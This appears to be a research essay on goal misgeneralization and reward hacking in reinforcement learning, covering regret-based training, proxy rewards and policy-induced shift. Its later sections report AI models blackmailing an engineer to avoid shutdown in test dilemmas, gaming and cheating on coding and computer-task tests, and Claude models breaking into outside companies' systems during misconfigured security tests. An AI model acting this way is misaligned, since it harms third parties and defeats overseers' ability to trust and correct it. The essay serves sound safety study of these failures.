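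For example, suppose the proxy policy loses 0.8 in each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up 1% of training and 90% of deployment, and the tolerance is 0.01. The average losses are

training: 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008

deployment: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

The training loss is within the tolerance, so training may stop at this policy, which then loses most of the achievable reward in deployment.

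A larger share of distinguishing levels would limit how often the policy can follow the proxy goal. If these levels make up 10% of training, a policy with an average loss of at most 0.01 can lose at most 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1 on average in them. Following the proxy goal loses 0.8, so the policy can do it in at most one in eight of these levels. If they make up only 1% of training, the limit rises to 1, and the policy could follow the proxy goal in all of them. If no average loss were allowed, any positive share would be enough, because the policy would have to be optimal in every level that training can draw.

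The theorem shows only that training can end with the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of their analysis any tendency of networks to learn some goals more easily than others. If a network learns to recognize cheese more easily than corners, it might learn the intended goal from very few levels that distinguish that goal from the proxy.

### Why the largest regret gives the policy away

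The same proxy policy has a regret of 0.8 in its worst level, no matter how often distinguishing levels occur, as long as the teacher can choose one. If the largest regret can be at most 0.01, training can't stop at this policy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return is within ε of the best possible under every distribution of levels. They assume the policy can see which level it is in, so it can act optimally in each one and the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore on average under any distribution. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best average return under every distribution is within ε of minimax regret.

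The guarantee weakens only gradually as the teacher gets worse. For example, if the teacher finds levels whose regret is within 0.05 of the true maximum, the tolerance grows from 0.01 to 0.06.

The guarantee is weaker still if the agent can't see which level it is in. The loss it allows then grows by the difference between the lowest achievable worst-case regret and the lowest achievable average regret in deployment. In the earlier example of two T-mazes that look alike, the lowest worst-case regret is 1. In the ordinary mazes of that example, the lowest regret is 0 and the best return is at most 0.9. The guarantee therefore allows a loss of more than 1 in mazes where the agent can lose at most 0.9, so it rules nothing out there. As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest the refinement by Beukman and colleagues, which minimizes regret in stages.

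The two theorems use the same symbol for both tolerances, but the one on largest regret is harder to meet. A policy can fail completely in one level out of a hundred and still get its average loss below 0.01, but it can't fail in any level if its largest regret must be below 0.01. The theorems therefore compare what each objective rules out, but don't establish how much training it takes to reach either one.

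### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three mazes of 13 by 13 cells with randomly placed walls. In each, they varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0 and 100%. They measured the agents' return in 256 distinguishing levels.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Typical training level | Distinguishing level | Share that randomization needed |
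|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, a mouse earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. A mouse that picks up every key it can find does nearly as well as possible when keys are scarce, but when keys are plentiful it wastes time collecting ones it will never use.

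When distinguishing levels made up a smaller share of training than the table lists, agents trained with domain randomization did badly in those levels. In the two cheese worlds, they still did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they went efficiently to the corner or the dish, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn. CoinRun's 2% is therefore not a general rule.

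The regret-based methods were robust prioritized level replay, which stores random levels with high regret, and ACCEL, which also makes edited copies of them. The researchers ran each method with two measures of regret. One used the exact best return, which a separate program computed for each level. The other estimated the best return from the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

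When 1% of the training levels in Cheese in the Corner were distinguishing levels, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested. At the lowest share, the experiment's settings imply that a training run in either cheese world draws about 1.6 million random levels, of which only about 16 are distinguishing. ACCEL could still work with so few because a mouse that runs to the corner has high regret in them. These levels therefore stay in the buffer, and edited copies soon join them.

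The researchers tested one agent from each Cheese in the Corner training setup, moving the cheese around a single maze. Some agents had blind spots, cheese positions where they did badly.

### Longer training and a less conspicuous dish

One objection to these comparisons is that domain randomization might only need more time. Longer training lowers the tolerance ε, so a given share of distinguishing levels should have more effect. The regret-based methods also took about twice as long to run in the cheese worlds, because they have to evaluate levels without training on them.

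Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore extended training in Cheese on a Dish. With 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, domain randomization gradually stopped producing agents that went for the dish. The smaller the share of distinguishing levels, the less the extra training helped. Even with more than seven times as much training (1.5 billion steps against 200 million), domain randomization was less robust than most of the regret-based methods, so the doubled running time doesn't explain the difference.

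The threshold also depends on how easily the agent can perceive the proxy. In the main experiments, the agent received the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn from. When the researchers supplied each position once, all methods were fairly robust even at small shares. Repeating the dish's position made domain randomization much more prone to learning the wrong goal but hardly affected the regret-based methods.

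This result fits the color experiments, where the image encoding helped determine which goal the agent learned. It also means that no single percentage is safe for every task. With randomization, the share of training environments that must distinguish the intended goal from the proxy depends on how much easier the proxy is to learn, and the designer usually doesn't know what the proxy is. A regret-based teacher doesn't require that knowledge, because it searches only for lost reward.

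### Where the regret methods failed

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. Where chests are rare, an agent that chases keys is unlikely to get a high return by chance, so its best result so far is poor and its estimated regret is too low. The teacher then skips the levels that would correct the agent. The faulty estimates hurt ACCEL more than robust prioritized level replay, apparently because ACCEL has more freedom to change the levels.

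Using exact regret avoided this problem, but the researchers could compute it only because the world is tiny. Their program found the best return in a level by comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests. The best return for a robot in a kitchen can't be calculated this way.

Better estimates might help, but they could reproduce the agent's mistake. Mead and colleagues' score is meant to detect opportunities that an agent reached and then missed, but it relies on the agent's own predictions of future reward. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that predicted reward was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. An agent with these predictions could run past a coin without the score registering a missed opportunity. In a level where the agent sometimes hits the coin by accident, a record of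 the rewards it actually received would be more reliable.

The regret-based methods also failed when training contained no distinguishing levels and the edits couldn't create any. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move walls and the mouse's starting position but not the cheese, so it couldn't create distinguishing levels when the cheese was always in the corner. In a further experiment, ACCEL could also move the cheese to a random cell. It then filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented misgeneralization, even though the original training distribution had no such levels.

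The designer therefore has to let the cheese's position vary. The designer can do this without knowing that the corner is a proxy, but neither method protects a designer who never thinks of moving the cheese.

### Why the worst return is a poor guide

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training on the levels with the lowest return may not stop an agent from pursuing a proxy goal, even though such an agent gets a low return in levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. A teacher that minimizes return selects levels in which even the best policy gets little, so the agent never has to get a higher return in other levels than it can get in those.

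Suppose the best possible return in the hardest maze is 0.3. A mouse that gets 0.3 there and at least 0.3 in every other maze has the best possible worst-case return. In a maze where 0.9 is possible, it can visit the corner first and get only 0.3 for reaching the cheese late, without lowering its worst-case return. If the set also includes the earlier maze with the cheese behind solid walls, a mouse that always ignores the cheese has as good a worst-case return as any other.

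In experiments with this objective, most training mixes produced a teacher's buffer in which about 80% of the levels had no path to the cheese, compared with about 18% of randomly drawn ordinary levels. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels. They failed to learn anything useful, which is worse than the misgeneralization that the theorem allows.

The problem disappears if the best possible return is the same in every level, because the level with the lowest return then also has the highest regret. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning also evaluates a policy by its worst return, so it can have the same weakness if some models in the set offer little reward.

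### Whether the reward can be trusted in rare levels

Seeking out distinguishing levels works only if the reward is correct and someone can generate those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to the wide range of situations that simulators and learned world models can now produce. This is reasonable for the position of a coin, but harder to defend for situations that depend on how people respond to an agent, or for states that only a stronger policy can reach.

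Reward errors may harm regret-based training more than domain randomization, because regret-based training can learn from 16 levels among 1.6 million even if the rewards in those levels are wrong. Suppose a programming error in one level out of 100,000 gives a reward of 1 for entering an empty corner and nothing for the cheese. Under domain randomization, the error can change the average return by at most 0.00001, so the agent will probably never learn from it. A mouse that goes to the cheese has a measured regret of up to 1 in that level, so a regret-based teacher would select the level repeatedly. ACCEL might also fill its buffer with edited copies of it.

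Some methods can use levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy even if those levels give no reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) started with a *CoinRun* agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end. They let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward. Their algorithm compared the new images with those from training and produced two candidate reward functions, roughly "get the coin" and "go to the right". A person could then choose between them by looking at one example image for each.

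After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. A simple program that always moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.5%. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, reached 65.4%. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check, and even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The experiment suggests that a person can sometimes supply the missing information with a single answer, but the person still needs to see levels in which the candidates differ.

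### More cases of the same kind

Evidence from language models suggests that the variety of distinguishing cases matters as well as their number. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce misbehavior in Anthropic's Claude models. They tested models in fictional dilemmas where a model could advance its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They then generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model refused the unethical option.

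This reduced the rate of misbehavior on the test from 22% to 15%. Training on responses in which the model also reasoned about the ethics of the situation reduced it to about 3%. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on a separate automated audit. Training on a much smaller dataset, in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma, worked as well on the test as training on the largest set of similar cases, and led to less misbehavior on the audit.

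The comparison with mazes is loose because most of these experiments trained the model to imitate good responses, not to maximize a reward, and nobody had defined a proxy goal in advance. But the pattern would be a problem for either side of the argument. A mouse that has seen many mazes with the cheese near the corner might learn to search near the corner. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues limited the cheese in their distinguishing levels to a region near the corner, domain randomization failed for every region size they tried, while the regret-based methods succeeded in some cases.

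### What would settle the question

If the designer already suspects a proxy, occasional levels that distinguish it from the intended goal may well be enough. It is easy to put the cheese elsewhere in 10% of mazes, and randomization needed only about that share in the three grid worlds. The reason to search for distinguishing levels is that there may be proxies nobody has thought of, and levels that expose those will be rare. The grid-world results support searching when regret is computed exactly, but in the most complex of the three, ACCEL with a realistic estimate of regret did worse than plain randomization.

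A decisive experiment would compare domain randomization with regret-based training on a task too large to compute regret exactly. Both methods would get the same total computing time, including the time a teacher spends evaluating levels. The experiment would vary the share of distinguishing levels, train many agents with different seeds at each share, and include proxies that the experimenters had not planted. If the share that randomization needs kept falling as training grew longer, even rare distinguishing levels would be enough, given sufficient training. If that share leveled off while regret-based agents stayed reliable below it, a designer would have good reason to spend computing time searching for distinguishing levels.

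The test levels should also separate the goals in ways the training levels did not, since Kutasov and colleagues found that success on familiar cases can be misleading. The experimenters should put a known number of reward errors into the rare levels. If regret-based training learned these errors as readily as the intended goal, its advantage would depend on how well the designer can check the reward in the levels the training finds.

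## Why a stronger policy poses a different problem

Even if a designer could check the reward in every situation that came up in every training level, a mouse could still run into problems later in an unchanged maze. It could become good enough to reach a place where no mouse had been and the designer had not checked the reward, such as the pantry that opens only after ten bites in a row.

### Two rewards, one training run

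Let R be the intended reward and R̃ a proxy. Let T be the set of all state-action pairs that have positive occupancy for at least one training policy in at least one training level. Suppose R and R̃ agree on every pair in T. Then for any training policy π and training level θ, the difference between the two returns is

(1 / (1 − γ)) Σ d(π, θ)(s, a) [R(s, a) − R̃(s, a)] = 0

because the bracket is zero inside T and the occupancy is zero outside it.

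The rewards match at every step. If two training runs start from the same network and use the same random numbers, one with R and the other with R̃, both agents visit the same states, collect the same rewards and make the same adjustments. They therefore end with the same policy, whichever reward the designer meant.

Adding levels helps only by enlarging T, and a new level adds a pair to T only if some training policy reaches that pair. Extra mazes therefore provide no information about the pantry if no mouse in those mazes can enter it.

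Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a related result for the reverse problem, in which an algorithm infers the reward from observed behavior. Even unlimited recordings of an optimal policy leave the reward effectively unconstrained in states the policy never visits, except that leaving the visited states can't be worth more than staying. We can't infer even that much from a clumsy mouse's absence from the pantry, since the mouse may have been unable to get in. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity, but they note that if the states an agent can reach in the new environment are very different, the inferred reward depends mostly on the built-in tendencies of the learning algorithm.

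The argument implies that the training reward gave the agent no incentive to behave well in the pantry, not that it will behave badly there. Its behavior there depends on how the network generalizes from the places where it was trained. The argument doesn't apply to exact planners, for which the designer has to get the reward right in every state in advance.

Neural-network policies usually give every action at least a tiny probability, so few reachable states are strictly outside T. The practical question is how small a reachable state's occupancy is.

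### Ten correct steps

Call the pantry state x, and suppose a mouse tries to get in once per episode. It needs ten correct bites in a row, and gets each one right with probability p, so it reaches x with probability p¹⁰. Any other outcome pays 1. Reaching x pays 2 under the proxy, because the pantry is full of cheese, and −10 under the intended goal, because the household needs that cheese for the winter. Without discounting, the expected returns are

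proxy: 1 + p¹⁰

intended: 1 − 11p¹⁰

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of reaching x | Proxy return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 1.11 | −0.18 |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 1.35 | −2.84 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 1.90 | −8.95 |

The two returns differ by about 0.01 for the weakest mouse, which is easy to mistake for noise, and by almost 11 for the strongest. The maze is the same in every row, so the whole change comes from the policy.

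Randomizing the maze hardly affects these numbers. Changing the color of the walls doesn't change p. If varying the friction makes the weak mouse's p 0.45 in half the levels and 0.55 in the other half, it reaches x in 0.14% of episodes instead of 0.10%, and its intended return is 0.98. If the same variation makes the strong mouse's p 0.985 in half the levels and 0.995 in the other half, its intended return is −8.96 instead of −8.95. A designer could also start some episodes inside the pantry, but would have to think of the pantry first.

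The theorems of Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't cover this example either. By their definition the maze is a distinguishing level, because a mouse that pursues the proxy perfectly always ends up in the pantry. But it is the only level in both training and deployment, so the distribution of levels doesn't shift. Their theorems compare one policy's performance under two distributions, and here only the policy changes.

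Regret doesn't reveal the problem either. If the training reward is the intended one, the best return is 1 and the weak mouse's regret is only 0.01, so a teacher is unlikely to pick this maze. If the training reward is the proxy, the best return is 2, so a teacher that computes regret exactly would find a regret of 1 and keep choosing the maze until the mouse got in.

### Training follows the policy

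However, reinforcement learning continues to collect experience as the weak mouse's policy improves, so an agent that starts to reach x also starts to receive the reward there. At p = 0.7, a mouse gets into the pantry 28 times in 1,000 episodes and loses an average of 0.31 per episode, which a learning algorithm should easily detect. Even at p = 0.5, a run of 100,000 episodes includes about 98 visits to the pantry.

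With the intended reward, every improvement in biting lowers the return, so the mouse should learn to leave the wall alone long before it reaches p = 0.99, unless it picks up the skill from another task. Shah and colleagues' forest agent behaved much as this objection predicts and eventually learned to chop sustainably.

This objection is strong, and probably decisive for an agent that keeps learning in a simulator with a correct reward. But it applies only if the agent learns from its own recent behavior. Wibowo and colleagues describe two common settings where the training data come from somewhere else. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, and the learned policy may choose actions that the recordings barely cover. In off-policy learning, the agent updates its estimates using older experience, and the updated policy then visits a different mix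 of states.

### Where the correction fails

Continued training also makes things worse if the reward at x is wrong. In the table, the proxy return rises from 1.00 to 1.90 as the intended return collapses, so training on the proxy keeps reinforcing the wrong behavior. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in language models whose reward comes from a learned evaluator. Early in training, a high score usually reflects quality. Stronger optimization then pushes the model toward kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score becomes unreliable.

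*Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked the proxy and true rewards of a legal reasoning model as it trained on a proxy reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed flat. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. More training didn't correct the model, but it also didn't do the kind of damage in the pantry example.

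A larger model doesn't necessarily avoid reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of three sizes to answer medical questions, with a weak model as the grader and a panel of stronger models as a check. The larger models did better by the panel's standards. But the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak grader newly counted as met, and that share grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes.

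The correction also fails if the ability arrives after training. A mouse with p = 0.5 that trains for only 1,000 episodes has a 38% chance of never seeing the pantry. If it never does, and someone then gives it sharper teeth that raise p to 0.99, it will probably get in on its first attempt without having learned what happens there. Developers routinely do something similar when they give trained language models new tools, longer tasks or more computation. Strictly speaking, giving an unchanged policy a longer task is an exogenous change, as it was for the agent that kept collecting shields, but here too the training reward did not cover what the agent will find.

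*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) shows that a longer task can reveal behavior that a short test would miss. Language models played ten word-guessing games in a row, with a memory that carried over between games and a hidden way to find the answers. Two of the five models never cheated in this setup. The other three often needed several games to discover the trick, and once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

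*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that people and other agents may respond strategically to a deployed policy, and that stronger policies may provoke larger responses. These responses change the environment's dynamics, whereas the maze in the example stays fixed. The consequence for training is similar, though, because the responses don't occur until someone deploys the policy.

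Finally, a single visit to x may do too much damage, even if the mouse learns a great deal from it afterwards. If the penalty for reaching x were 10,000 instead of 10, even the weak mouse would have an average intended return of −8.77, nearly as bad as the strong mouse's in the table.

### Early evidence from four simulators

Pan and colleagues, whose example of the car on the ramp appeared earlier, studied what happens when more capable agents are trained on flawed rewards. They used four simulators: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes, and the video game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine proxy rewards that differed from the true reward in known ways. They measured capability mainly by the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions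 and the quality of its observations.

In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as capability rose. In four of those five, it fell sharply at some threshold, usually because the agent switched to a different kind of behavior. For example, only the larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. In the COVID simulator, the proxy left out the political consequences of restrictions. Larger networks imposed strict rules before there were many visible signs of infection. These rules kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but they would have been unpopular. A designer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would not have predicted these changes.

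The other measures of capability mostly showed the same pattern. In *Riverraid*, where the proxy underpenalized jerky movement, longer training at first improved both rewards but later reduced the true reward. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing for infections had a similar but smaller effect.

Greater capability was sometimes harmless. In another version of *Riverraid*, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start, where it could survive indefinitely.

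Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward, which depends on the states a policy visits. They compared each policy from the first 1% of training with the one that later achieved the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the later policy but usually still high, and it was negative for only one proxy. A designer who had checked the proxy on the early policy's behavior would therefore have trusted it too much.

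These results are good evidence that a wrong reward can become more harmful as an agent improves, but weaker evidence about states that only a strong policy can reach. Stopping a car is easy, and the small networks may well have done it by accident during training without adopting it as a strategy. The experiments don't show whether the stronger agents discovered new states or got better at exploiting familiar ones.

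The researchers also tried to detect the bad policies automatically. They took a small network with acceptable behavior as a trusted reference and measured how much its actions differed from another policy's in the states the other policy visited. On some traffic tasks, the best detectors rated a bad policy as more anomalous than a good one about 89% of the time. But every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

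### Newer agents

Studies of language-model agents from 2025 and 2026 don't show that more capable models always behave worse. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so models could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated in 54% of cases on one set of tasks. But newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

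*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. Coding agents received 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel, along with visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores. This isn't surprising, because the gap measures incompetence as well as gaming, and a weak model may fail to make a large program work without gaming the tests.

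The results for longer tasks and extra computation fit the pantry example better. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Letting an agent search longer didn't reliably close the gap, and in several setups the worst cases got worse. A longer search produces better programs, but also more candidates that score well only on the visible tests.

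In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step computer tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. Ability alone didn't predict which models took them. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the standard tasks with no recorded exploits, while OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% and exploited a shortcut in 11.8% of runs. Training method seemed to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which shares its base model but was trained mainly through reinforcement learning. The two models' later training also differs in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

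When Thaman made the honest work harder without adding shortcuts, all 13 models used exploits more often. The two models that had previously used none rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, though neither increase is statistically significant on its own. Exploit rates also rose with the number of linked tasks, with a jump at the fifth, the first task where the agent couldn't check its work against the grader's criteria. Longer tasks can therefore raise exploit rates by leading to a new kind of situation, as well as by adding steps.

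This helps explain the conflicting trends. A more capable agent can reach more harmful states, but it can also finish more tasks honestly, so it has less reason to enter those states. The pantry example includes only the first effect, since the mouse always tries to get in. Çağatan and Zhao interpret reward hacking as a structural result of optimizing proxies with capable models, not of particular training choices. However, Thaman found large differences between equally capable models, which suggests that training choices matter a great deal.

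In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, especially with a better reward, but the largest still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the best conditions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from such comparisons, because the models also differ in training, prompts and design. Most of these tests can't show whether a model had seen similar situations in training, so they don't measure policy-induced shift directly.

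### A misconfigured test and the models' own conduct

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models were taking security tests that required them to find secret information on a practice machine. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic had disclosed three of the cases in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and at first considered them closer to operational failures than to model failures.

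The configuration error was an exogenous change, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But the models still had to reach the outside systems through their own actions, in sessions of about 10 to 34 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 took more than 1,800 actions on its intended target before it turned to a real company with a nearly identical name. A much weaker agent with the same connection would probably have gotten stuck long before that.

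To find out how much the models' own judgment contributed, the researchers reran them from points in the original sessions with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behavior didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped. Opus 4.7 already recognized that the company was real but assumed the test covered it. It engaged with the company's system in about 69% of the unaltered reruns, 23% of those with a notice that access was forbidden, and none of those with an explicit prohibition from the operator.

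The other two models showed more restraint. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, although it usually continued when the researchers reran the session. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that its task had become impossible and tried to quit, but another configuration error prevented it. It tried to quit seven more times before the session ended, but it also broke into an outside system during that time.

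Anthropic concludes that the error in the test environment exposed a second failure, in the models' behavior. A separate case, which can't be blamed on an accidental connection, supports this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in the institute's own test, and the model again took unauthorized actions.

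The incidents also partly resemble the indistinguishability argument, because many of the models' training environments were simulations, where a reckless action harms no real system. Such environments don't show whether a model would hold back if the harm were real. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behavior by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic suspects that such training may incline models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. However, this behavior became rarer during training, so the reward wasn't clearly encouraging it, and the researchers found no single root cause.

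The most capable model did not behave worst. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the more capable Mythos 5.1. Both rates may be inflated because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior.

Some of the difference may come from training environments that make a task impossible and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 in scenarios kept out of training, compared with 4.1 for the released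 model. The added environments gave the model practice at stopping when it couldn't finish a task legitimately, and some of this carried over without the environments having to reproduce the incidents.

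## Whether wider randomization can cover the states a policy creates

A designer who worries about what a mouse will do in the pantry could start some training episodes there. The starting position is part of a level, so a weaker policy can start in any state that a stronger one might reach. Even a clumsy mouse then spends time in the pantry. This turns a policy-induced shift into an exogenous shift, the kind that domain randomization was meant to handle.

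If a fraction ε of episodes starts in state x, every policy has an occupancy of at least (1 − γ)ε in x. The reward in x can then affect what the agent learns, so two training runs whose rewards differ only in x no longer have to be identical.

What the mouse learns depends on its exact starting state. A mouse that starts inside the pantry can learn how to behave there, but it gets little practice at staying out, because none of its own actions brought it in. Suppose it starts after nine correct bites instead, and gets the tenth right half the time. If it keeps biting, it gets in about 500 times in 1,000 episodes, compared with about once from the ordinary start. With the intended reward, it should soon learn to leave the wall alone.

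### What the designer needs

This approach needs a simulator that can start in the chosen state, a way to find that state, a correct reward there, and a manageable number of such states.

Starting the simulator in a given state is easy in a maze, but harder if the agent has a memory, because the state then includes what the agent remembers. A mouse that has just bitten a wall nine times may behave differently from one placed in front of a wall that is already weakened, so the designer may have to supply the memories as well. A simulator also can't start in a state that depends on people's reactions unless it simulates the people.

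If the designer mistakenly rewards the mouse for getting into the pantry, starting it with nine bites already taken efficiently teaches it to break in. But listing unusual starting states also lets the designer check them before a strong policy reaches them.

The number of states can grow very quickly. If a maze has 50 wall blocks and a mouse can bite each one between zero and nine times, the walls alone have 10⁵⁰ possible conditions. A neural network can generalize from a sample of them, but the sample has to include the few in which something important happens.

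Finding those few is probably the hardest part. A regret-based teacher could do some of the searching if it could add one bite at a time to the starting state, using small edits like those in ACCEL. Under the intended reward, a mouse that gets each bite right half the time and always tries to get in has a regret of 0.01 from the ordinary start, 0.34 after five correct bites and 5.5 after nine. Each added bite doubles the regret, so the teacher would tend to keep the edited level and edit it again. But the designer first has to think of letting the condition of the walls vary.

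### Letting an agent explore first

Another way to find starting states is to have an agent reach them by exploring. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) developed such a method, called Explore-Go. At the start of each training episode, an exploring policy that ignores the reward moves through the level for a random number of steps. The main agent takes over wherever that policy stops and trains only on what happens afterward. Because the exploring policy reaches these states through ordinary actions, the simulator doesn't need a special function for starting in arbitrary states.

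In one example, an agent has to reach the center of a cross-shaped world. Each of the four training levels has its own background color and starts the agent at the end of a different arm, so an agent that always takes the shortest route can learn to choose its direction by color. When exploration first moves the agent to other arms, it has to reach the center from every arm against every color, so color no longer predicts the right direction. The standard agent solved all four training levels but failed when the background was a new color. The agent with exploratory starts generalized much better, although it had never trained on that color either.

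Weltevrede and colleagues then trained agents on 200 levels of a world with four connected rooms and tested them on 200 others. Exploratory starts improved the results there and in a first-person maze, even though the explorer's steps counted toward the total training time. Exploring throughout the episode covered more states and actions but led to worse generalization. Weltevrede and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps exploring seldom finds out what its own policy would have earned from the new states, so its value estimates there are poor.

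Most of the evidence comes from tasks in which the agent has to reach a place. The four-room world is small enough for the researchers to list every state, and nothing in it requires ten correct actions in a row. An earlier version of the work, *Explore-Go* (2024), notes that an agent can learn to react correctly in all reachable states, meaning those that some policy could reach in the training levels. The pantry is reachable in this sense, but the agent still has to get into it while exploring.

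Whether an explorer opens the wall may depend on how the wall looks. Weltevrede and colleagues' explorers earn a bonus for reaching states they have rarely visited. If each bite visibly deepens a hole, every correct bite leads to a new state and earns a bonus. If the wall looks the same until it breaks, the explorer has to open it by luck.

The explorer can also be more capable than the main agent. A designer could train an explorer to bite extremely well, let it open every wall in the simulator, and start the weaker agent in the states it finds. This may be the best argument for wider randomization, because a strong explorer can find the states that a strong policy might create while it is still in simulation, where it can do no harm. The method fails if the main agent later gains an ability that the explorer lacked, such as using a new tool.

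### Habits that a policy creates for itself

In the cross-shaped world, the misleading link between color and direction came partly from the levels, because each level paired one color with one starting arm. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) showed that an agent's policy can create such a link even if the levels contain none.

In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal in the first cell and has to go to the goal of the same color at the far end. The reward is 1 for the right goal, -1 for the wrong goal, and -0.1 for each step. The agent sees the signal only once but can remember it. One good policy goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follows the upper or lower path to the end. The agent's position then shows which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still choose correctly.

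The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made agents slip from one path to the other. Agents that relied on their position could no longer choose the correct goal. The routes they now took had been possible in the original maze too, but the agents had stopped taking them.

To confirm the cause, Suau and colleagues changed the signal in the agents' memory and measured how much their choice of action changed. After 10,000 training steps, the remembered signal strongly affected the choice near the goals, but after 100,000 steps it mattered only in the first cell. The agents had learned to use the signal where they needed it, then lost this ability as they settled into a routine.

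Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. Let Φ(s) be the features of state s that the agent takes into account. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state s and action a,

Rπ(Φ(s), a) ≠ Rπ(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the probabilities of the next features differ in the same way. The left side is the reward in the states that have these features and that the policy visits. The "do" on the right side, a notation from the study of causes, means setting the features by intervention, so that every state with these features counts, visited or not. If the only feature is "at the green goal", the left side is 1, because the policy goes there only after a green signal. The right side can be 1 or −1, because an agent that ends up there by some other route may have seen either signal.

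The researchers compared two standard learning methods. PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns only from the current policy's recent experience. DQN (deep Q-network) also learns from older experience stored in a replay buffer. They trained both without ice, then tested them in the maze with ice.

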